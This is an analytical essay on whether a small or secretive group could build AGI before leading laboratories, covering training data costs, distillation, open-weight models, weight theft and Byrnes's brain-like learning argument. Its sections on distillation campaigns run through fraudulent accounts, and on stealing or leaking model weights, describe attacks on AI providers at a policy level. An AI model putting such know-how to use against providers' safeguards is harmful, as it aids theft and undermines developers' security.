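Laboratories also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write difficult tasks and grade the answers. Many of these tasks go into environments, which are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. An environment might contain a software project with a bug, and tests that show whether the model has fixed it. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

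A small group can replace some of this. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments, and mathematics and programming tasks are fairly cheap to produce because a computer can check the answers. Tasks that need an expert's judgement are much more expensive. If a specialist at $100 an hour needs ten hours to write and check one task, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million, a fifth of a $50 million budget. A group could afford that in one or two fields but not across nearly all intellectual work.

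Records of real use are the hardest data to replace. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures implying that OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026. That is more than all of FineWeb every day. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so this isn't a count of its training data, but it suggests how much the company can learn about what people want models to do and where the models fail. The free public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are tiny by comparison. Each began with about a million conversations, mostly short chats with models from 2023 and 2024, and they contain very little of the long, multi-step work that developers now train models to do.

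Even companies with many customers want more of these records. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, extended a free trial of its own model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use for training. An unscrupulous small group could buy transcripts as well, but it couldn't easily choose what they contained, and it wouldn't have customers whose daily use revealed its latest model's mistakes.

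### Pirated books

US law on training with books is still unsettled, but piracy has proved expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could scan print copies it had bought. He did not extend fair use to the company's library of pirated copies. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had offered poor evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic settled its case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works (Fortune, 2026). The settlement sets no precedent for other courts.

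The threat of damages deters a clandestine group much less. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for most wilful infringement. Even at the minimum, damages for 500,000 books would be $375 million. Damages for about 67,000 books would bankrupt a group with $50 million, so copying the rest would add almost nothing to its financial risk. If the group never releases a product, authors may never learn that they have reason to sue. Its members could still face criminal charges, and a group that hopes to attract investors later would have more to lose.

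Pirating books would not help the group much. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. At 130,000 tokens each, that is about 0.9 trillion tokens before removing duplicates, or 6% of the size of FineWeb. The books might noticeably improve the model's knowledge of specialised subjects, but they contain no reinforcement learning environments or records of customers using AI.

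### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can replace some of the expensive data, because a strong model can write worked solutions far more cheaply than a specialist can. The developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of prompts and stores its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

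Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $p_{\text{student}}$ is the probability the student gives that token. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also copy its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text.

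Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little distillation can cost. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at November 2026 rental prices. They later made a second version with answers from DeepSeek's R1. In data compiled by Epoch AI, the original Qwen model scores 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the first distilled version scores 59.6% and the second 63.6%. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1. The second version closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original Qwen model and R1, though the scores come from different testers.

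The $20 covered only the last step. Alibaba had already paid to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and somebody else had paid for each teacher model. The thousand examples probably taught the student model to use knowledge it already had, by reasoning at length before answering, rather than much new science.

A distilled model (the student) tends to be less capable than its source (the teacher). Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, so even a perfect score would only make it a copy. The student also learns only from the prompts its developer chose to send, and a smaller student may lack the capacity to reproduce everything in the answers. Some developers hide or summarise their model's reasoning, which removes the most useful part of the answer. The teacher's owner may also have a better model by the time the student is ready.

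A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher in a narrow field. If a program can check the teacher's answers, the developer can discard the wrong ones and train only on the rest. The developer can also combine several teachers with different strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. But the improvement then comes from the checking, the combination or the extra training, and the leading laboratories can do all of this with more computing power.

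### What laboratories reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI warned Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models and hiding the practice (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period.

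| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

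These totals are not counts of training examples. Anthropic believes Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work, so some of the exchanges also served paying users. Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

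US agencies went further than the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models and calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. The claim about strategy makes sense if it refers to post-training, where a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect. It can't mean that distillation replaced pre-training, because even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the 15 trillion in a typical pre-training dataset.

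The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. This objection matters because the figure has encouraged a lot of hope about cheap AGI. Just Security similarly argues that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency. But the advisory's account of DeepSeek is muddled. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but both came out after that period and after the first releases of V3 and R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the list doesn't show that DeepSeek needed those models for the breakthrough that made it famous.

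The accusers have a commercial interest and have published little that outsiders could check. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes newer allegations from October as unverified, and says Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. It carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which provides evidence, independent of the American companies, that distillation is widespread. The article also says distillation is not illegal in itself, although it may breach a provider's terms.

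A small group could pay for a campaign of the size Anthropic reported in February. If each exchange returned 10,000 tokens at $25 per million, the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, then 16 million exchanges would cost $4 million. Getting that many answers without the provider noticing would be harder. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic gave an early estimate that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%, and said it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

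Nobody can distil a model that they can't query. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. If a laboratory built AGI and used it only internally, outsiders couldn't distil it until the laboratory sold access.

### Downloading a finished model

Downloading an open-weight model avoids most of the data problem, because the weights already contain what the model learned from the developer's data. How useful this is depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Estimates of this lag range from about three months to a year.

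| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip | Data to August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

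Epoch AI bases its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

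Epoch thinks its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Developers can more easily practise on tasks that resemble a test when its questions are public. A separate comparison of 17 benchmarks supports this explanation. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a given score and an open one doing so, which was 8 to 10 months for private benchmarks and 4 to 6 for public ones. Some of the difference may come from faults at the companies that host open models for testers, and some important models weren't tested on every benchmark. The private figure still seems the better guide to new kinds of work, because nobody has had a chance to practise for them.

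Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They chose different benchmarks for each of three eras, rather than following a single index, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks they chose. They admit that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though the open Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

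Comparing release dates understates the leaders' advantage. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic had finished training Mythos up to 114 days before it released Fable. A laboratory that builds AGI could therefore have it for months before the public lag begins. Open-weight developers also hold back finished models, but the relevant period in a race starts when the laboratory first has the system.

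The one-chip estimate is instead about what a person can run at home. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit in the memory of a top gaming chip, assuming each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes after compression. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch then measured how far the best models of that size trailed the frontier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index (a combined score), 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 in LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

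The longer lag in LM Arena suggests that small models are better at exams than at satisfying users, although the votes partly reflect taste. The calculation also leaves room for only 8,000 tokens of working text, while Epoch observes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. Fitting 20,000 tokens would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Epoch's data stops in August 2025, so it doesn't show whether small models have kept pace with the long-running agents of 2026.

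The best open models need more than a gaming chip, but a small group could afford to run them. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which barely fit in compressed form on a server with eight H100s. Renting such a server costs about $24 an hour at November's price.

### Can the group improve what it downloads?

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than seven months after xAI released Grok 4, and the two models have similar scores on the index (148.2 for K2.5 and 147.4 for Grok 4, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges). But Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train K2.5, about 86 times less than xAI used for Grok 4. Renting that much compute at November's prices would cost about $12 million, which a small group could pay.

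This is faster than the catch-up formula suggests. Even if efficiency improved 60-fold a year, an 86-fold saving would take just over a year. Grok 4 may have been an inefficient use of computing power, and Epoch labels its figure for that model speculative. Moonshot could also learn from the leaders' models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI claim that it used data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. So the final training run isn't necessarily what stops a small group from building a good model after the leaders have. But Moonshot had hundreds of employees, a large stock of data and money for the experiments that showed which run was worth doing.

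A group that downloads the model can avoid spending even the $12 million and put its budget into post-training. With 1,000 chips for 100 days, it could add $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of further training, more than half of what Moonshot used for the original. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 this way in 2025, starting with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and training it further with reinforcement learning on about 500 H200 chips. The result did well for its size but didn't overtake the leading closed models.

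To reach AGI first by starting from an open model, the group would have to catch up with the frontier and then move beyond it before anyone else did. Better scaffolding or post-training might provide a large gain, and individuals have already built impressive systems on models they rent. But the leaders could also use any improvement they learned about, so the group would have to keep its improvement secret or reach AGI before anyone copied it.

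A small group starting from somebody else's model would also depend on companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. Meta released the Llama models as open weights, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way. A company that thought its next model might be AGI would have strong commercial and safety reasons not to publish the weights.

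### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model could avoid the lag that comes with downloading one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and described a level of security that would probably stop each one. The third class most closely matches a small criminal group. It consists of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. The fourth has about 100 people, up to $10 million and the resources of a state, such as legal protection at home.

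The researchers concluded that a laboratory could defend itself against the middle class of attacker with strong measures that were already available. It could not yet stop the most capable states if they made theft a top priority, and doing so would take years of work and probably help from governments. A small group might have enough money to reach the fourth class, but it wouldn't have a state's legal protection or intelligence capabilities. A well-defended laboratory should therefore be able to stop most small groups, but would remain vulnerable to a few governments.

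Defenders and attackers have both improved since 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for its most capable models, designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It does not claim that this security would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. AI has also made attackers less dependent on large teams. Anthropic reports that criminals and a lone activist each attacked several victims in sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This weakens RAND's assumption that ten people can do no more than ten people could in 2024.

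Anthropic's cases are much weaker evidence that such a group could steal a frontier model. The victims included an airline, an energy company and software suppliers, which had less reason than an AI laboratory to protect one particular set of files against determined thieves. In one case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. That is roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, so the size of the files alone is not a sufficient defence. But the customer data was probably easier to reach than a laboratory's weights.

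Weights can also leak without a break-in. Meta gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral. An outsider needs less skill when more people legitimately have a copy. A laboratory that believed it had AGI would probably let very few people handle the files, so an insider's help would be more valuable and harder to get.

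In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that efforts to take American AI capabilities would, at their most extreme, involve substantial support from China's national security agencies. His argument fits RAND's conclusions. States have the best chance of stealing AGI, and a small group is more likely to succeed as part of a state's operation than on its own.

### What a thief still lacks

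A stolen model is useful only to someone who can run it. A group with 1,000 H100s could run a fair number of copies, but OpenAI had about 1,700 times as much capacity at the end of 2025. The group would also need to make the software work on its own hardware, which could take a while if the laboratory had designed the model for different chips.

Someone who stole a model's weights wouldn't get the training data, environments or code that produced them, or the staff who know which experiments failed. The thief could train the model further, as with any open-weight model, but would find it hard to produce the next generation. Leading laboratories replace their models within months, so a thief with an ordinary frontier model would soon fall behind.

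A stolen AGI, unlike a weaker stolen model, could by definition do most of the intellectual work of the staff the group lacks, including AI research. The group could ask it to rebuild the training code, write new tasks and look for more efficient methods. This might let a small group make progress much faster than any human team of its size. But the laboratory could do the same with far more copies, so the group would gain a dangerous capability without necessarily taking the lead.

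### Does stealing AGI count as developing it?

One way to decide who developed a stolen AGI is to ask what would have happened without each party. The thief needed the laboratory to build AGI, but the laboratory would have built it on the same date anyway. The thief has therefore obtained AGI but not developed it, even if the public first hears of the system from the thief. The same applies to a group that downloads AGI or distils it from an existing system.

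The Soviet atomic bomb is a harder case. Spies gave Soviet scientists detailed information about the American design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and assemble the weapon. It makes sense to say that the Soviet Union developed a bomb, but not that it did so first or independently. Stealing finished weights is more like stealing the bomb itself. Stealing a laboratory's research notes and then training a new model would be closer to the Soviet case, but the group would again need computing power for the training.

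A small group could be first through one kind of theft, in which it steals a model that falls just short of AGI and adds the missing step. The group would deserve credit for that step, since AGI would have come later without it, but its idea would have been useless without the laboratory's model. A forecast should count this case, along with the legal version that starts from an open-weight model, separately from building AGI from scratch. For the group to succeed, the missing step would have to require few enough resources for a few people to complete it, and be obscure enough that the laboratory, with the same model and many more researchers, had not already found it.

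## Could an undiscovered method let a small group get there first?

A group with 1,000 H100s would need a secret method about 150 times as efficient as the leaders' methods to match even Grok 4's training run. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a much larger improvement. He thinks that training a different kind of AI to human level will one day take only about one gaming chip, and that a small group will build it with almost no warning. The idea is older than today's language models, and if he is right, the leaders' advantages in chips and data hardly matter.

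### A brain in a box in a basement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would improve, first on a blog in late 2008 and again before an audience in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges.

Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean a sudden jump in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting this to take weeks or hours rather than years, though he also wrote in 2008 that his argument would survive if it took two years. He thought a well-designed mind would need less data and fewer calculations than a human brain, so a small pool of programmers could teach it at first. In 2011 he described the likely builders as a team much like the small AGI projects of the time. They would combine some deep insights of their own with published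 ones and build an AI able to reprogram itself in their basement. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. He guessed that the field needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect.

Hanson replied in 2008 with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team spent years doing this, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to an astonished audience. If a few insights and a head start could put a small team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's should have done so. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

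In 2011 Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. He thought a mind's power comes mainly from the huge stock of knowledge and routines it has built up, and only a little from its basic design. He compared a mind to New York. Somebody could lay out a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies in everything already in it. He gave the basement scenario a small chance and was happy for some people to work on it.

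Yudkowsky answered that a small difference in design can matter more than any amount of content. His example was the chimpanzee, whose brain has almost the same areas as a human brain but which no amount of teaching can turn into a scientist. Hanson suspected that the difference between chimpanzees and humans had more to do with humans' social instincts. He did accept that a small lead could become a large one by one route, copying a human brain in software. A nearly correct copy would be useless, but a correct one would immediately have everything the person knew. The first team to make one could then run many copies, if computing was cheap enough by then.

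Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described today's industry very well. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the way gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Progress in AI has been faster than that, and a single general design now handles language, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But laboratories get their results by training that design on trillions of words with enormous numbers of chips, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms, and says that even the accounts most favourable to him attribute about half of AI's progress to computing power.

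In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, thought the size of the winning project would depend on the kind of breakthrough. Copying a brain in software would take a large project, because it needs many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. An AI made of many parts, which developers must tune to work together and then fill with custom-made knowledge, would also favour a large project. But if the AI were a simple system that depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or even one person might build it. He added that a small project has a better chance if most earlier progress is public, since it may then have to supply only the last idea.

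Language models don't fit neatly into either of Bostrom's categories for AI. Their basic principles are simple enough that a programmer can write a small one in a few hundred lines of code, but the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A small group therefore needs a method that is both simple and cheap, and Byrnes expects that such a method exists.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's version, published in 2025, starts from the human brain, which shows that some learning method can do everything people expect of AGI. He thinks the method is fairly compact. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes believes it starts out almost random and acquires nearly all its knowledge through learning. The 25,000 or so genes in the human genome must also specify the whole brain along with the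 rest of the body. This one design let people invent farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah hadn't needed. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes then claims that large language models lack this method, and that more data, post-training or scaffolding will never supply it. He thinks they get almost all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go far beyond it. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help. Groups of people can do this, but he thought the systems of 2025 were nowhere near it.

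He expects the new method to need less than a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which would be about 1/25,000 of what xAI used for Grok 4.

He also expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over at most two years. He reasons that an AI that doesn't imitate people has to work everything out for itself, so most of the difficulty comes early. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work on such a program goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and making it superhuman after that takes very little more. Anyone who expects slower progress, he argues, has to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments,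 and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain.

AlphaZero is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules settle who won. An AI learning medicine or business has to wait for results from the outside world, and faster chips don't make those arrive sooner. But people learn these subjects from limited experience, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might not need to wait very long.

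*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a very different estimate of the remaining work. Byrnes reads it as implying that the step to superintelligence takes millions of person-years. The company in the scenario gets through this quickly because AI systems do the research. At one point it runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human speed, which amounts to 15 million person-years of work a year. Only an organisation with a vast number of chips could do that, whereas ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years.

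Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known. That figure counts those who could repeat the achievement, but who gets there first also depends on who discovers the method. Byrnes thinks the likely discoverers are researchers who test new ideas on toy models and put their papers and code online. They may well be few and poor, but they aren't secretive, so his argument supports the idea of a small group getting there first much more strongly than that of a secretive one.

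### The computing power in a childhood

Byrnes's estimate of the computing power required looks less strange next to estimates for the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain. In one method, he counted the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each receives on average between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. Imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives $10^{13}$ operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives $10^{17}$. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough.

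The training compute for a brain-like AI is then roughly

$$C = F \times T$$

where $F$ is the brain's operations per second and $T$ is the length of a childhood in seconds. Eighteen years is about $5.7 \times 10^{8}$ seconds. The table uses the same rental price and utilisation as the earlier calculations.

| Brain's operations per second | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost |
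|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 2 | $12,000 |
| $10^{14}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 17 | $120,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 170 | $1.2 million |
| $10^{16}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,700 | $12 million |
| $10^{17}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 17,000 | $120 million |

A small group could afford every run except the largest. Byrnes's limit of a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which would cost $41,000. It corresponds to a brain that performs $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, a rate towards the low end of Carlsmith's range but well inside it. A run of that size would take more than seven years on one top gaming chip, or about two months on ten H100s. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, so he must have an even smaller run in mind, but a small group could afford either.

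The table shows what training might cost if software learned as efficiently as a brain. If the first version were 100 times less efficient, the middle estimate would rise from $1.2 million to $120 million. The estimates also cover only the learning done in a childhood, not the evolution that produced the brain's learning method. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that simulating all of that evolution would take about $10^{41}$ FLOP, far beyond anyone's reach. Researchers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did, but finding the method could still be expensive even if training with it is cheap.

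Memory could be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Storing the brain's 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of Nvidia's RTX 5090 and slightly more than that of 1,000 H100s. But nobody knows how much useful information a synapse contains. Kimi K2.5 has only about a trillion parameters and probably holds more facts than any person, so an AGI might manage with far fewer connections than a brain. Fitting one on a single gaming chip still looks optimistic, but a few dozen data-centre chips would suit a small group almost as well.

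### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Many people look for an invention that would be worth a fortune, so one team seldom finds a huge improvement that everyone else has missed for years. Christiano also argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That version would be useful enough to attract money and competitors, so the largest companies would probably be using the method by the time it reached AGI. He expected the effects to be so gradual that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in a single year.

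Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to a few, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. A simple idea can also be hard to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. If Levent Alpöge's proof of November 2026 holds up, a valuable result still went undiscovered for more than a century, but an employee of a frontier laboratory found it using the laboratory's own model.

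A better reply for Byrnes is that computing used to cost far more. If chips have improved by 1.4x a year since 2011, a training run that costs $1.2 million today would have cost about $180 million when Yudkowsky described his basement scenario. Few people could have tested a brain-sized learning method at that price, so their failure to find one before the 2020s is weak evidence that none exists. Language models may also have drawn talent away from the search. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because laboratories stopped publishing their best work and everyone else turned to language models.

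Christiano's point about slightly worse versions is harder to answer. Byrnes argues that an early version of a brain-like AI would attract little attention or money, because language models would already do everything it could do. That is plausible while the AI is at the level of a small child, but less so once it can learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as an adult, which language models have difficulty with and employers would pay for. The builders could still get far without being noticed if the AI made all this progress within one training run, which Byrnes doesn't rule out.

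### Experiments and rival designs

A new method also needs many tests before it works, and a laboratory can pay for far more of them than a small group can. Ideas that succeed in small models often fail in large ones, so a small group that can't run large experiments might not know which of its ideas are good.

How serious this is depends on how much computing power AGI needs. If a full training run costs $41,000, a group with $7 million for computing can do about 170 of them, so it can test its ideas at full size. At $1.2 million a run, it can do only five or six, although it could test many of its ideas on smaller versions first. At $120 million a run, it can't do any. Plentiful chips are therefore an advantage mainly if AGI is expensive to train, which Byrnes denies.

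Even so, the first successful version of something usually costs much more than later ones. Grok 4, for example, cost much more than Kimi K2.5. Similarly, an AGI method that eventually runs on one gaming chip might first work in a clumsy form that needs 10,000 data-centre chips. The group that gets it onto the gaming chip would then be a follower, even though Byrnes would be right about how little computing power AGI needs.

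Other evidence comes from attempts to replace the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models use. Several alternatives, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, handle long texts differently and have matched the transformer in some tests, but none has clearly beaten it overall. If such different designs perform about equally well, the design may matter little, and most of the gains may come from data and computing power.

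But developers train all of these networks in almost the same way, by having them predict text. The alternatives may share a limit that comes from this training rather than the network. Byrnes wants to replace the learning method itself, so the experience with Mamba and the others is weak evidence about his proposal, though it does show how hard it is to improve on something that thousands of people have already refined.

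Some researchers doubt that the cortex uses an undiscovered method. It seems to learn by predicting what will happen next, much as language models do, so what language models lack may be found in other parts of the brain, such as those that handle motivation and reward. AGI might then be a language model with a few additions. That would favour whoever has the best language model, although a small group might still contribute one of the additions.

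### Would a large laboratory get there anyway?

A laboratory could find the new method itself or copy it from whoever found it first. The laboratories employ thousands of researchers, and even if most work on language models, a few dozen pursuing unusual ideas would match a small group in size. Several neolabs are also looking for new methods, with far more money than a small group has. Academics make up much of the rest of the field. Clandestine groups are likely to contain only a tiny fraction of the people searching, so the discoverer probably won't belong to one unless secrecy makes researchers more inventive.

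A secretive group has one advantage in that it can read everything others publish without revealing its own work. In 2011 Yudkowsky told an audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson answered that most organisations accept some leaks because they learn so much from other organisations' leaks. But a group that never shows anyone its work misses out on criticism and on the improvements outsiders would have made.

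Whether a laboratory can copy the method and overtake a small group depends on how much work remains when it finds out. Suppose that 30 person-years of work remain after the first impressive result. Ten people would need three years, while 300 laboratory researchers could in principle finish in about five weeks. Work rarely divides that neatly, but the laboratory would have plenty of time to overtake a group that published its first result. If only one person-year remains, ten people would need five or six weeks, and the laboratory may not even notice in time. Byrnes's low estimate of the remaining work therefore matters far more to a small group's chances than his estimate of the computing power, because the amount of work left determines whether anybody has a chance to react.

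Laboratories might also use AI systems to search for a new method. Coding agents already take minutes to write and test programs that would take an engineer days, so a laboratory could use thousands of them to try out new learning methods. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, like search engines and programming libraries, rather than become researchers in their own right. He says it matters little to him if he is wrong, because his concern is what happens after someone has found the new method.

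A small group can rent AI agents, and one gifted person with a laptop can now do work that once needed a team. But a laboratory can run many more agents and can use its newest model for months before outsiders have access. If finding the method takes a lot of automated searching, the laboratories have the advantage. A small group would do best if finding it takes one human insight that AI systems can't supply.

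### Have language models stalled?

Evidence from 2026 counts against the claim that language models will stall, which is the part of the argument that can be tested soonest. Byrnes said in 2025 that people would probably find out "quite soon". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its estimate was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results don't show whether a model could run a business.

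In an interview in February 2026, Byrnes said that he had never had a firm view of how far language models would get, but that, if pressed, he supposed he was surprised by how powerful they had become. He also withdrew the word "plateau", and now says that language models will keep improving but will never match people in certain respects. He gave the example of chess programs, which still improve every year without getting any better at the things they can't do.

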